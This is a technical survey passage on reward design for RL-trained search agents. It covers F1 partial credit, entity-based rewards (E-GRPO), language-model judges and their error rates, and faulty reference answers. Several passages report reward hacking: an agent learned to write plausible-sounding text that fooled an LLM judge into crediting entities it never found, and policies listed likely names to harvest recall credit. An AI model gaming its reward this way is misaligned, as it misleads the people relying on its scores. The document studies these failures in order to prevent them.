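The main argument for F1 in training is that it can distinguish between rollouts that EM would all score 0. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) chose F1 for *SAAS*, a method for discouraging unnecessary searches, because it gives a smoother signal than a right-or-wrong score.

Suppose five rollouts on the Nobel Prize question answer "Wilhelm Röntgen", "Röntgen", "Marie Curie", "Albert Einstein" and "Henri Becquerel". EM gives all five a 0, because even the two right answers omit the "Conrad" in the reference, so under GRPO the question contributes nothing to training. F1 gives 0.8, 0.5 and three zeros. The advantages are then about +1.63 and +0.72 for the two right answers and −0.78 for each wrong one, which is roughly what a designer would want.

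In that example, the partial credit goes to right answers that EM rejects. The case for partial credit is weaker when all the answers are wrong, because the score depends on the wording of the final answer and not on how well the agent searched. R1-Searcher includes a question about when the last king from Britain's House of Hanover died. The reference answer is "20 June 1837", when William IV died. An agent that wrongly settles on George IV answers "26 June 1830" and scores 0.33, because both kings died in June. An agent that settles on George III answers "29 January 1820" and scores 0, although it is no more mistaken about what to search for. An agent that correctly identifies William IV but answers "1838" also scores 0, even though it got further than the other two.

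GRPO can make this worse. If one of five rollouts earns 0.33 and the rest earn 0, its advantage is +2, the same as a fully correct answer would get in its place. This happens because dividing by the standard deviation removes the absolute size of the reward and keeps only how it compares with the others in the group. A partly correct answer therefore gets a smaller advantage than a fully correct one would only if another rollout in the group earns a nonzero reward. Normalizing over a whole batch of questions, as R1-Searcher's training algorithm Reinforce++ does, largely avoids this problem.

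The problem partly corrects itself, because a rollout that gives the exact answer earns more than any near miss, and training then reinforces it. This makes F1 safer than the arithmetic checker that gave near misses full marks in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. F1 does the most harm on questions that the policy never answers correctly, where the best-scoring rollout in each group is a wrong answer that shares a few words with the correct one.

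F1 also gives a missing answer the same score, 0, as an answer with no matching words. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) attributes some agents' failure to keep answering to this equal scoring.

### Thresholds and mixtures

One way to remove credit for accidental overlap is to set low F1 scores to 0. For their HotpotQA experiments in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026) give a reward of 1 for an exact match, the F1 score if it is at least 0.3, and 0 otherwise. Exact matches already have an F1 of 1, so this reward differs from plain F1 only for scores below 0.3.

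The cutoff removes the reward for a stray matching word in a long answer. It also limits lists: five one-word guesses that include the right one earn 0.33, but six would earn 0.29, which the cutoff reduces to 0. It has no effect on a list of two, on the wrong dates that earn 0.67, or on George IV's date of death, which earns 0.33. The software's feedback to the agent also labels any answer above the cutoff "partially correct", which is misleading for a date with the wrong year. Terzolo and colleagues were comparing training algorithms and did not vary the cutoff, so their results don't show whether it helps.

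Averaging F1 with EM discourages listing more effectively. Sun and Kazakov tried a reward of half EM and half F1. If one of two equally long candidates is correct, listing both earns half of 2/3, or 1/3, whereas naming the likelier one earns at least 1/2 on average. Longer lists also earn less on average than naming the likeliest candidate. A list of j candidates earns at most 1 ÷ (j + 1) when it contains the right one, and the chance that it does is at most j times the probability of the likeliest candidate. The expected reward for listing is therefore at most j ÷ (j + 1) times that for naming the likeliest candidate alone.

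The mix also discourages vagueness. "June 16" without a year now scores 0.4, and adding a year raises the expected score if the year has a more than 10% chance of being right, compared with 40% under plain F1. But a correct answer in different words loses half its credit, so "Wilhelm Röntgen" scores 0.4 instead of 0.8.

Under GRPO, the protection works only if at least one rollout in the group matches the reference answer exactly. If none does, the mix gives every rollout half its F1 score, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the halving. The advantages are then the same as under plain F1, so a list of guesses can still receive the highest one.

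Sun and Kazakov's own run with this mix ended with no valid outputs. Because they used a knowledge-graph tool and a weak starting model, the run is little evidence of how the mix would do with text search. It does illustrate a limit of any overlap score, which can give partial credit only when there is an answer to compare.

Tang and colleagues also use F1 as a condition for other rewards. In the later stage of SAAS training, a rollout loses reward for unnecessary searches only if its F1 is exactly 1. This condition stops the agent from giving up searches before it can answer correctly, but it can also make a padded answer score higher than an exact one. Suppose, for illustration, that the penalty is 0.1 per unnecessary search, and a rollout with a correct three-word answer made two of them. It would earn 0.8. With one superfluous word in the answer, its F1 would fall to 0.86, but it would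 avoid the penalty and earn the full 0.86.

### Credit for entities found during the search

Zhao, Li and colleagues base partial credit on the agent's reasoning instead of the wording of its answer. Developers often create hard training questions by replacing names in easy ones with descriptions. For example, "Who was the director of Titanic?" can become a question about the director of the 1997 film starring the actor who won an Academy Award for *The Revenant*. The agent has to recover the names removed along the way, Leonardo and Titanic. Developers normally discard these names, but Zhao, Li and colleagues keep them for a method called E-GRPO.

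After each rollout, a program checks which of the saved names appear word for word in the model's reasoning. It divides the share found by the highest share in the group, which gives a number between 0 and 1. The reward is then:

- 1 if the final answer is right
- α times that number if the final answer is wrong
- 0 if the rollout breaks the format or runs too long

The weight α defaults to 0.3. If one rollout names both the actor and the film, another that names only the actor and gives the wrong director earns 0.15. A third that names neither earns 0.

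Zhao, Li and colleagues first checked whether this number is related to success. They ran an existing 7-billion-parameter agent eight times on each question and compared its right and wrong rollouts. The right rollouts named more of the saved entities on average in 1,939 questions, while the wrong ones named more in 487. Because the comparison is within each question, differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the result. There is no comparable evidence for F1 on wrong answers, and the House of Hanover example suggests the link would be weaker.

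The method also improved the trained agents. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a local copy of Wikipedia averaged 64.2 over seven question sets, compared with 61.4 for the same model trained with ordinary GRPO. Another, trained on the live web, rose from 6.3 to 9.3 on BrowseComp and from 33.0 to 36.9 on GAIA, although the GAIA gain is only about four of the 103 questions used. A 30-billion-parameter model gained between 0.6 and 1.4 points on four hard benchmarks.

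Of the partial-credit weights (α) tested, 0.3 was the best on all four benchmarks. At 0.5, the agent did worse than with no bonus on two benchmarks, the same on BrowseComp and slightly better on GAIA. In a group where every answer is wrong, the value of α makes no difference, because it multiplies every reward and cancels when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. The harm from a larger weight therefore probably came from groups with both right and wrong answers, where it narrows the gap between their rewards.

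The method depends on checking names in a way that is hard to exploit. In preliminary experiments, Zhao, Li and colleagues used a language model to decide whether the reasoning mentioned an entity. The agent learned to write long, relevant-sounding passages that led this model to give credit for entities the agent had not found. Plain string matching prevented that. They also excluded the retrieved pages from the check, since a name can appear in a search result without the agent using it. String matching misses alternative spellings, so they later had a language model write 5 to 10 variants of each name in advance, which added 0 to 0.7 points.

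Even so, E-GRPO measures only recall, so an agent loses nothing by mentioning wrong names in its reasoning. The MaskSearch model exploited the same gap in its answers. *LongTraceRL* (2026), which trains models to reason over long documents, provides evidence that this can matter. It normally gives credit for intermediate findings only when the final answer is right. When every rollout could earn that credit, the average score fell from 59.0 to 57.1, and the policy tended to list likely-looking entities from the text. Its final answers and intermediate findings both scored lower during training, but its combined reward ended up higher because rollouts with wrong answers could now earn credit too.

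The two results may differ because a model given a long document can easily copy names from it, whereas a search agent has to find most of them first. The rewards also differ. E-GRPO always gives a right answer the full 1, while the LongTraceRL variant takes a weighted average of the two scores, so a right answer with few intermediate findings earns less than 1.

Partial credit can also come from a language model that reads the final answer. *LexiHorizon* (2026), a method for training agents on long searches, uses a judge that scores answers 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, from incorrect to fully correct. Such a judge can give 0 to the date of the wrong king's death, even if the month matches the reference answer, and 1 to "Second" when the reference answer is "2".

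## Language-model judges: how they score an answer and where they err

A judge compares meanings instead of characters or words. But its verdict depends on the model used and the wording of its instructions, so two judges can disagree about the same answer.

### One judge call

After a rollout ends, a typical judge call goes like this:

1. The scoring program extracts the text between the answer tags, as it would for exact match (EM).
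2. It pastes the question, the reference answer (or list of accepted answers) and the agent's answer into a fixed prompt.
3. It sends the prompt to the judge, which replies with a verdict and sometimes a short reason.
4. It finds the verdict in the reply and converts it to a number, usually 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect.

The judge in this procedure is not given the searches or the retrieved passages, so its score doesn't show whether the agent found the answer or guessed it. Wan and colleagues instruct their judge not to work out the question and to treat it only as context for the comparison. Comparing answers is much easier than the agent's job, so a small, cheap model may be good enough.

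A judge can run out of tokens before it gives a verdict. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared many judges and in some tests limited their replies to eight tokens. Models that reason before they answer, such as the Qwen3 series, reached the limit without returning a valid verdict. If a training program scored such replies as 0, every correct answer judged this way would be a false negative.

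Judge prompts range from a few sentences to a page of rules. The very short prompt used to test R1-Searcher asks GPT-4o-mini for "True" or "False", and counts a prediction as correct if it fully matches the meaning and key information of the reference answer. It has no rules for numbers, partial names or hedged answers, so the model decides how to treat them.

OpenAI's grader for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions published in 2024, includes rules and worked examples for these cases. It grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. An answer counts as not attempted if it lacks the required information but doesn't contradict the reference, as with "I don't know". If a developer converts the grades to a reward of 1 or 0, a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both receive 0. Distinguishing them requires a third reward value.

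Wan and colleagues' prompt has two grades and twelve numbered rules. *SearchArt* (2026), a framework from Huawei Cloud for training search agents, includes a stricter evaluation prompt. It has the judge pick out the final answer, give a three-sentence reason and return true or false in a fixed, machine-readable format.

The judges that developers use in training vary as much as the prompts. Wan and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheapest models, and also tried OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano. They report that the developers of WebExplorer, another web agent, used DeepSeek-V3, and *Chaining the Evidence* used its successor, DeepSeek-v3.2. Both DeepSeek models have 671 billion parameters. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *s3*, used a much smaller judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, compressed to run faster.

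### What judging costs

A training run needs up to one judge call per rollout. Wan and colleagues sampled eight rollouts on each of 64 questions at every step for 320 steps, or 163,840 answers. Their printed prompt is several hundred words long, so this estimate assumes 1,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens per call. At 10 cents per million input tokens and 40 cents per million output tokens, roughly what small models cost in 2025, judging the whole run would cost about $23. It would cost about $115 with a judge five times as expensive, which is how Wan and colleagues describe Gemini 2.5 Flash relative to Flash-Lite.

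Live web searches can cost far more than a small judge. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SearchGym*, consider one pass over 30,000 questions with eight rollouts each and three searches per rollout. The 720,000 searches would cost more than $500 at commercial rates. Zhang and colleagues train on F1, which takes almost no compute, but judging the 240,000 answers would add only about $34 under the assumptions used earlier.

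Time can matter more than money, especially for a team that runs the judge on its own hardware. Jiang and colleagues train a model that only searches, while a second model with fixed weights writes the answer from the search results and also serves as the judge. A training step took 5.7 minutes on five GPUs, compared with 1.8 minutes for Search-R1. Judging accounts for only part of the 3.9-minute difference, which also includes writing the answers. The delay hardly mattered because their searcher needed only about 20 steps. Over the roughly 2,100 steps they give for Search-R1, an extra 3.9 minutes per step would add more than five days.

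A hosted judge can score many answers at once and can start on short rollouts while longer ones are still running, so it may add little delay. However, training then depends on an outside service. If a call fails, the program should retry it, because recording a 0 would penalize the agent for a network error.

### How the prompt decides near misses

Most answers are easy to judge. The hard ones are near misses, which are wrong or incomplete answers that resemble the reference answer.

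Wan and colleagues' rules allow minor typos and alternate spellings. Two of the answers they print differ from the reference by a single letter. They accept "Akela" for the leader of a wolf pack, which the reference misspells as "akele", and reject "Laurel McGraw Wagner" for an illustrator whose first name is Lauren. Both decisions are sensible, but the typo rule fits both answers equally well, so a judge has to use its own knowledge of names to separate them.

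Shortened names cause a similar problem. "Wilhelm Röntgen" should pass under any of these prompts when the reference includes his middle name. "Curie" is harder if the reference is "Pierre Curie", because the judge must decide whether Marie could also fit the question. Wan and colleagues' rules allow common abbreviations but don't cover surnames on their own.

One of SearchArt's sample questions asks which city a royal figure's brother was in when he received a telegram, and the reference answer is "Shiraz". A judge should reject the answer "Iran", which is true but too broad, because the question asks for a city. If the question had only asked where the brother was, the right verdict would be less obvious.

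An answer may instead leave out the broader place. The SimpleQA grader doesn't penalize omitting information that the question makes obvious, so "San Francisco" passes for "San Francisco, California" if the question asks for a city. Wan and colleagues tell the judge to consider only what the question requires, but also to insist on every part of a multi-part reference answer. The fragrance question asks for a city and state, so "McComb" alone is wrong under both rules. If the question asked only for the city and the reference answer still included the state, "McComb" would be correct under the first rule and wrong under the second.

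SearchArt's prompt requires numbers to match exactly, so 3.14 fails if the reference is 3.14159. The SimpleQA grader requires a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. If the reference is 120k, then 115k and 124k pass but 113k fails.

Wan and colleagues accept numbers within a percentage tolerance unless the question demands exactness. This is reasonable for populations, but it could cause errors with years. The years 1909 and 1911 differ by about 0.1%, so even a 1% tolerance would let the wrong year through if the judge applied the number rule. A separate rule allows dates to differ only in format, but it comes after the number rule in a list that the judge is supposed to apply in order. The judge evidently applied the rules as intended, since "June 16, 1909" appears among the answers that Wan and colleagues count as wrong. A sentence exempting years from the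 tolerance would make the prompt less dependent on the judge's interpretation.

Judge prompts differ in how they treat an answer that lists alternatives, such as "1911 or 1912" when the reference is 1911. Wan and colleagues' judge should mark it incorrect, because their rules reject uncertain answers and answers that add a claim in conflict with the reference. The SimpleQA grader also rejects it, since 1912 contradicts the reference. SearchArt's prompt tells the judge to extract the final answer but doesn't say what to do if there are two. Jiang and colleagues ask their judge whether the prediction contains any of the accepted answers, and "1911 or 1912" does, so their judge has much the same weakness as cover exact match (CEM).

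A judge can remove the incentive to list several answers without rejecting every list. In the treaty example from the earlier sections, the agent gives 1911 a probability of 0.4 and 1912 a probability of 0.3. Answering 1911 alone gets an average reward of 0.4. If the judge accepts a two-year list that includes the right year with probability h, the list's average reward is 0.7 × h, which is more than 0.4 only if h is above about 57%. Adding 1913, with probability 0.2, lowers that threshold to about 44%. To keep both lists from beating the single answer, the judge must therefore reject somewhat more than half of the lists that include the right year.

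Strict rules against hedging also have a drawback, because they give an agent trained on them a reason to sound certain regardless of how sure it is. Under Wan and colleagues' rules, "I think it was 1911" is incorrect even if the year is right. The SimpleQA grader accepts a hedged answer if it includes everything required and nothing false, so the agent can express doubt but can't list alternatives.

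### Five answers under four checks

Suppose the question asks for a director's date of birth and the reference answer is "June 16, 1911". The table below shows the answers from five rollouts. Each cell gives the reward, with the GRPO advantage in parentheses. The strict judge in the last column accepts only the full date, in any format.

| Agent's answer | Right? | EM | CEM | F1 | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
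| June 16, 1911 | yes | 1 (+2.00) | 1 (+1.22) | 1 (+1.18) | 1 (+0.82) |
| 16 June 1911 | yes | 0 (−0.50) | 0 (−0.82) | 1 (+1.18) | 1 (+0.82) |
| June 16, 1909 | no | 0 (−0.50) | 0 (−0.82) | 0.67 (−0.42) | 0 (−1.22) |
| He was born on June 16, 1911 | yes | 0 (−0.50) | 1 (+1.22) | 0.60 (−0.74) | 1 (+0.82) |
| 1911 | incomplete | 0 (−0.50) | 0 (−0.82) | 0.50 (−1.22) | 0 (−1.22) |

F1 scores the wrong date higher than the correct sentence. Both get a negative advantage, so training makes both less likely, but the penalty on the correct sentence is almost twice as large. EM gives the same score to the correct sentence, the reordered date and the wrong date. CEM accepts the correct sentence but not the reordered date. Only the judge gives a positive advantage to all three right answers and a negative one to the others.

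Those results assume the judge makes no mistakes, and a single mistake changes the advantage of every answer in the group. If the judge also accepted "June 16, 1909", four answers would earn 1 and each would get an advantage of +0.50, while the bare year's advantage would drop to −2. Training would reinforce the wrong date as strongly as the right one, whereas F1 discourages it in this group. If the judge wrongly rejected "16 June 1911" instead, its rewards would be identical to CEM's.

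The SimpleQA grader would probably mark "June 16, 1909" as incorrect and "1911" as not attempted, since "1911" leaves out the day and month but contradicts nothing. A developer could use these labels to penalize the false date more than the incomplete one.

### How often judges err

Li and colleagues compared judges' verdicts with human labels on 3,989 answers to expert-level questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. A reasoning model, QwQ-32B, wrote the answers, and the annotators marked 45% as right. In one test, the judges were given the whole response and could write up to about 4,000 tokens before giving a verdict. Qwen3-14B was the most accurate overall. It matched the human label 91.1% of the time and rejected 6.3% of the right answers (its false-negative rate).

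The false-positive rate isn't reported, but it can be estimated from the other figures. If f is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, then:

accuracy = 0.45 × 0.937 + 0.55 × (1 − f) = 0.911

This gives f ≈ 0.11, so the judge accepted roughly one wrong answer in nine. The same calculation for the larger Qwen3-32B gives a false-positive rate of about 20%, with a false-negative rate of 9.7%, so a larger judge does not always accept fewer wrong answers. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the rates are about 28% and 6.5%. The specialized verifiers, models trained only to check answers, tended to reject right answers more often than they accepted wrong ones. The best of them, xVerify-9B-C, accepted about 7% of wrong answers and rejected about 11% of right ones.

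The illustrative strict check from the first section accepts 70% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones, a difference of 0.68. The difference for Qwen3-14B is about 0.83, so on average the judge's reward separates right answers from wrong ones more clearly.

If an agent answers 1,000 hard questions and gets only 100 right, Qwen3-14B would accept about 94 right answers and 99 wrong ones, so more than half of the rewarded answers would be wrong. The strict check would reward 70 right answers and 18 wrong ones. A false-positive rate that does little harm when most answers are right can therefore make the reward unreliable when most are wrong, as on BrowseComp, where many 7-billion-parameter agents score in single digits.

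Judges probably do better on dates and names than these figures suggest, because the responses in Li and colleagues' benchmark averaged more than 4,500 tokens and many ended in formulas that can be written in several equivalent ways. Error rates also varied widely between subjects. Qwen3-14B rejected about 20% of the right answers in mathematics but only 1.5% in physics. The 11% estimate therefore does not apply directly to a search agent.

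### The Flash-Lite audit

Wan and colleagues checked their training judge on answers much closer to what search agents write. They took 1,176 questions from ten question-answering benchmarks, all with short reference answers, and had both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Flash judge an agent's answers. The two models gave the same verdict on 1,148 of them, or 97.62%. Wan and colleagues then went through the other 28 by hand:

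- In 13 cases, Flash wrongly rejected a right answer.
- In 11 cases, Flash-Lite wrongly rejected a right answer.
- In 4 cases, Flash-Lite wrongly accepted a wrong answer.

Flash-Lite was wrong in 15 of the 28 disagreements and Flash in 13, which is good evidence that the cheaper model is about as reliable. The more common error seems to have been rejecting a correct answer, which happened in 24 of the 28 cases.

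The audit is much weaker evidence of how often either model is wrong, because it examined only answers on which they disagreed. An answer that both models wrongly accept counts as an agreement, so the 15 and 13 errors are minimum counts. Such shared mistakes are plausible, since the same company trained both models and an ambiguous rule in the prompt, such as the one on numerical tolerance, could lead both to the same error.

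Wan and colleagues also compared 100 randomly chosen verdicts by Flash with their own judgment and found strong agreement. This check can catch mistakes the judges share, but the sample is small. Even if all 100 verdicts had been right, an error rate of up to about 3% would still be plausible. That rate would mean 35 errors in the 1,176 answers, which is more than the total number of disagreements.

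Shared mistakes matter here because Flash scored the finished agents. If the agent learned to write wrong answers that both models accept, its training reward and test score would both rise. Agents trained with GPT-5-Nano, a judge from a different company, did about as well on Flash's test as those trained with Flash-Lite, which is some evidence that the results don't depend on quirks specific to Google's models. Both groups did better than agents trained on F1, a comparison that a later section examines.

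### Rules first, then a judge

Some developers first run a string check, which takes little compute, and call the judge only if the check can't determine whether the answer is correct. For example, an answer of "June 16, 1911" doesn't need a judge when the reference answer is also "June 16, 1911".

*SearchArt* describes a reward of this kind. A program first tries rules such as exact match, numerical consistency and set equality. If a rule confirms the answer, the outcome reward is 1. If the rules are inconclusive, for example because the answer is a paraphrase, an alias or in another language, a judge gives it a score between 0 and 1. In the published formula, the rules can accept an answer or pass it to the judge, but they cannot reject it.

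If the rules accept 70% of right answers and the judge accepts 90% of the rest, the cascade accepts 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 97% of right answers. It also accepts exact matches that the judge would have rejected. Strict rules accept almost no wrong answers, so nearly all of those go to the judge, and the cascade's false-positive rate is about the same as the judge's. For example, the cascade would accept the wrong answer "June 16, 1909" whenever the judge does.

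Rules also save the fewest judge calls when most answers are wrong. If they accept 70% of right answers, they save 35% of the calls when the agent is right half the time, but only 7% when it is right 10% of the time.

The cascade that Jiang and colleagues use starts with a looser rule, which accepts any prediction that contains an accepted answer as a run of whole words. This is CEM without the accidental matches inside longer words. Only predictions that fail this test go to the judge. A list of guesses that includes the right one therefore passes automatically, and the cascade has the false positives of both checks. Jiang and colleagues also removed yes-or-no and true-or-false questions from their training data, because "not true" contains "true". Lists are less of a danger in their system because the model that writes the answers isn't being trained, so it can't learn to offer several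 guesses.

They chose the cascade over a judge alone because judging every answer was too expensive, although the judge alone gave slightly better results. The cascade matched human judgment on 96.4% of the samples they checked, compared with 15.8% for EM. EM's low figure mostly reflects how the answers were written. The fixed model that writes them tends to use full sentences, such as "The 44th President of the United States was Barack Obama", which EM scores 0. With a 7-billion-parameter model writing the answers, their system averaged 56.1 under the cascade and 17.7 under EM. The Search-R1 agent of the same size, which was trained on EM and so learned to answer briefly, averaged 52.7 and 43.6.

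A cascade could reduce the judge's false positives if its rules could also reject answers. For example, a program could give 0 to any answer to a date question that doesn't contain the reference year. This would catch "June 16, 1909" before it reached the judge, but it would also reject a right answer that writes the year in words or uses another calendar. SearchArt instead looks for bad verdicts afterwards, using a separate auditing system that reviews rollouts for unreliable judgments and for signs that the policy has learned to exploit the judge. After each experiment, SearchArt adds the failures found to the auditor's instructions. It keeps the revised instructions only if, among other tests, the auditor catches at least 95% of known exploits and wrongly flags fewer than 5% of normal rollouts.

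## Reference answers that are incomplete, ambiguous or wrong

Exact match (EM), token-level F1 and judges all compare the agent's answer with the same stored reference, so a faulty reference affects all three. Even a judge that compares answers perfectly gives the wrong reward when the reference is wrong. A judge can compensate for some faults in the reference, but usually not the most serious ones.

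### Four kinds of fault

In each row of the table, the agent's answer is right but differs from the reference. The last column gives the verdict of a judge that follows the reference.

| Fault | Question | Reference answer | Agent's answer | EM | F1 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing alias | Apple's chief executive (in 2021) | Timothy Donald Cook | Tim Cook | 0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Several right answers | Owner of the record label of the performer of "What Kind of Love?" | Warner Music Group | Sony Music Entertainment | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
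| Outdated fact | India's rank by nominal GDP | seventh | fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain error | The monkey in *The Lion King* | Kwaheri | Rafiki | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*What's in a Name?* (Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber, 2021) gives the Apple example, and *A²Search* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the record-label example. The singer, Rodney Crowell, released music on labels belonging to both companies. The other two examples come from an audit of Search-R1's training questions by Zhang, He and colleagues, who built SearchGym.

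"Tim Cook" differs from its reference only in wording, so a judge can accept it. The other three answers differ in meaning, and a judge that follows its instructions must reject them. An agent that wrote "Kwaheri" would get the full reward from all three checks.

In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023), human annotators checked 1,490 answers that 12 systems gave to 301 questions from Natural Questions, and accepted 493 that EM had rejected. About half of these meant the same as the reference. Another 21% answered questions that had a list of possible answers, 15% were more or less specific than the reference, and 14% involved ambiguous questions or wrong references. GPT-4, used as a judge, still rejected 137 of the 493. It accepted most of the answers that differed from the reference in wording or specificity,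 but did hardly better than EM on ambiguous questions and wrong references.

Zhang, He and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to check for such faults in the questions used to train Search-R1. It flagged 20.64% of the questions: 12.75% for having answers that change over time, 4.71% for being unclear, 2.82% for factual errors and 0.36% for mixing languages. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from a single model.

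The harm from an outdated reference depends on what the agent searches. Search-R1 uses a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which probably still gives India's old rank, so an agent that searches it can find the expected answer. An agent that searches the live web loses reward for finding the current rank. The problem should be worse for agents like those of Wan and colleagues, which search the live web and have today's date in their prompt.

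A wrong reference answer often does little damage under GRPO. If the reference is "Kwaheri" and no rollout gives that answer, they all score 0 and the question provides no training signal. A wrong reference does more harm when the agent sometimes gives it as an answer, because training then reinforces the mistake. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (*Noisy Data is Destructive*, 2026) found that accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong references rose, with a measurable loss at 20–30%. The models also reasoned less, averaging 932 tokens when every reference was wrong, compared with 1,343 when all were right.

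Zhang, He and colleagues blame faulty references for Search-R1's collapse after about 160 training steps, as recorded in its public logs. Their own agent trained stably, but with a different reward, different questions and a different search environment, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the references.

### When the judge disagrees with the reference

Judges don't always follow the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and told judges to grade by the reference provided. On Natural Questions, a plausible wrong reference lowered Qwen-2.5-72B's accuracy at grading by the reference from 91.6% to 86.4%, and GPT-5's from 99.5% to 98.3%. An unrelated name of the same type lowered Qwen's from 93.9% to 69.8% and GPT-5's from 98.4% to 95.7%. Detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning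 did not solve the problem.

The accuracy loss was most severe when the agent's answer matched the false reference and the judge rejected it anyway. In training, such rejections would partly correct for the false reference. A judge that rejects both "Kwaheri" and "Rafiki" gives every rollout 0, so under GRPO the agent learns nothing from the question, rather than learning the error. But the same tendency could do harm if the judge's knowledge is out of date, since it might reject a recent fact that both the agent and the reference have right.

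A judge can also accept a valid answer to an ambiguous question when the reference assumes a different reading. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports a manual check of 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash that found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the judge accepted an answer based on a more obvious reading than the reference's. That verdict was reasonable, but a developer can't rely on a judge to depart from the reference only when the reference is at fault.

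### Adding aliases

The older way to handle missing aliases is to store more accepted answers for each question, which helps EM and F1 without a judge. But most training questions have only one accepted answer. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) audited 169,615 questions, more than half of them from HotpotQA, and found that only 4.57% had several aliases.

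Si and colleagues looked up each reference answer in Freebase, a large database of entities, and added its other names. This raised the average number of accepted answers per question in Natural Questions from 1.74 to 13.04. For TriviaQA, they used aliases already collected from Wikipedia. With the added answers, the same model's EM score rose by 4.8 points on TriviaQA, 1.5 on Natural Questions and 0.7 on SQuAD, a set of questions written about Wikipedia paragraphs. The researchers checked 150 of the newly accepted answers and found that 145 were right.

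Kamalloo and colleagues found that human grading raised the score of a similar retrieval system by 12.9 points on their sample, far more than the 1.5-point gain on Natural Questions. An entity database mainly helps with names. It rarely lists other ways to write a number or a phrase, and it is not designed to list different valid answers.

Aliases had mixed effects on training. Si and colleagues used them to find more passages containing an accepted answer, and trained a model to extract answers from those passages. Scored against the original references, the model gained 0.9 points on Natural Questions and 0.1 on TriviaQA but lost 0.6 on SQuAD. Of 50 new SQuAD training examples they inspected, 16 were wrong. One question asks for the nickname of Everton football club, and the reference answer is "the people's club". The database lists "Everton F. C." as an alias, so an agent trained with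 reinforcement learning on the expanded list would be rewarded for copying the club's name from the question. The experiments did not use reinforcement learning, so they don't show how often an agent would exploit this.

### Removing faulty questions

Developers can also delete questions with doubtful references. Wan and colleagues had a language model review a mixture of 12,000 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA and 12,000 from a harder set called GenQAv4. The model had to decide whether each question met three criteria:

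- The question is clear and complete.
- Every reference answer is correct.
- No other correct answer exists.

The filter removed 62% of the original questions and 39% of the harder ones. The audit of Search-R1's training data, which also includes Natural Questions, flagged about 21%. That audit did not check for other correct answers, so some of the difference is expected.

The criteria explain how the filter could discard so many usable questions. One bad alias fails a question, so questions with long alias lists are more likely to be rejected. For example, if the model had an independent 5% chance of marking each alias wrong, it would reject about half of all questions with 14 aliases. This may partly explain why the easier set, which includes TriviaQA and its long alias lists, lost more questions.

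The third criterion is also difficult to check. The prompt contains only the question and its answers and mentions no search tool, so the model has to rule out every alternative from memory. An obscure question could fail because the model doesn't know enough about it. The harder set lost fewer questions, which suggests that difficulty was not the main reason for rejection, but some of the hardest questions may still have been lost this way.

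One rejected test question asks where *The Beach* was filmed in the country where Bodindecha was born. The reference answer is the island of Koh Phi Phi, but the crew also filmed in Phuket, Bangkok and Khao Yai National Park. The question is still a useful search task because the agent has to identify the country and then the location. It could have been kept by adding the other locations to the reference answer.

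After cleaning, Wan and colleagues ran 256 attempts at each question and kept those with a success rate of 2.5–50% in the original set and 2.5–10% in the harder one. This also removes many questions with plainly wrong references, which the agent almost never matches, along with valid questions that are too hard for it. The final training set had 5,512 questions. Agents trained on it scored higher, but the experiment introduced cleaning and difficulty selection together, so it doesn't show whether cleaning helped. They also cleaned seven of their test sets by the same criteria, so scores on those sets are weak evidence of how the agent handles the kinds of question that the filter rejects.

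### How A²Search finds other right answers

Zhang, Niu and colleagues keep ambiguous questions and add the missing answers. Their method, A²Search, treats disagreement among search agents as a sign that a question may have several right answers, then checks the evidence for each:

1. Five existing search agents attempt each question 16 times, producing 80 rollouts.
2. A judge removes rollouts whose answer matches the reference. If an agent never gave the reference answer, the program discards all of its rollouts on that question, on the assumption that the agent can't solve it.
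3. Four models from Anthropic and OpenAI read each remaining rollout and vote on whether its search results support the answer. At least three must agree.
4. One of those four models then groups answers with the same meaning. It keeps one from each group as an alternative answer and stores the rest as aliases.

The procedure started with about 3.99 million rollouts on 49,938 questions and ended with 19,529. It found alternative answers for 19.0% of the questions, ranging from 7.2% in 2WikiMultiHopQA to 27.6% in MuSiQue. Two of the researchers agreed with 96 of 100 answers that passed the three-vote threshold. With a one-vote threshold, almost three times as many rollouts would have passed, but the researchers' agreement was only 64%.

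The same procedure suggests that Wan and colleagues' filter was too strict. It found alternative answers for 8% of Bamboogle's questions, whereas the filter removed 42 of the 125, or about a third. Some of the removed questions may have been unclear or had wrong references, and the three-vote rule misses some valid alternatives, but these would have to explain a large gap.

A²Search is less useful when the reference answer is wrong, because it adds answers without removing the original, so "Kwaheri" would still be accepted. If no agent ever answered "Kwaheri", step 2 would also discard every rollout that answered "Rafiki".

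### Scoring whole answers

The agent trained on this data can give several answers, and the program scores them with answer-level F1 (AnsF1). This has the same form as token-level F1, with whole answers in place of words:

AnsF1 = 2 × matches ÷ (answers given + reference answers)

During training, an answer must exactly match the reference answer or one of its stored aliases. If the agent gives two aliases of the same answer, they count as one match but as two answers, so repeating an answer in different words lowers the score.

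The reward is then:

- 0 if the format is invalid
- 0.1 if the format is valid but no answer matches
- 1 − α × (1 − AnsF1) if at least one answer matches

The weight α is 0.4 by default. The table applies this to the record-label question, with both Warner and Sony as references. For comparison, the second column gives token-level F1 with Warner as the only reference.

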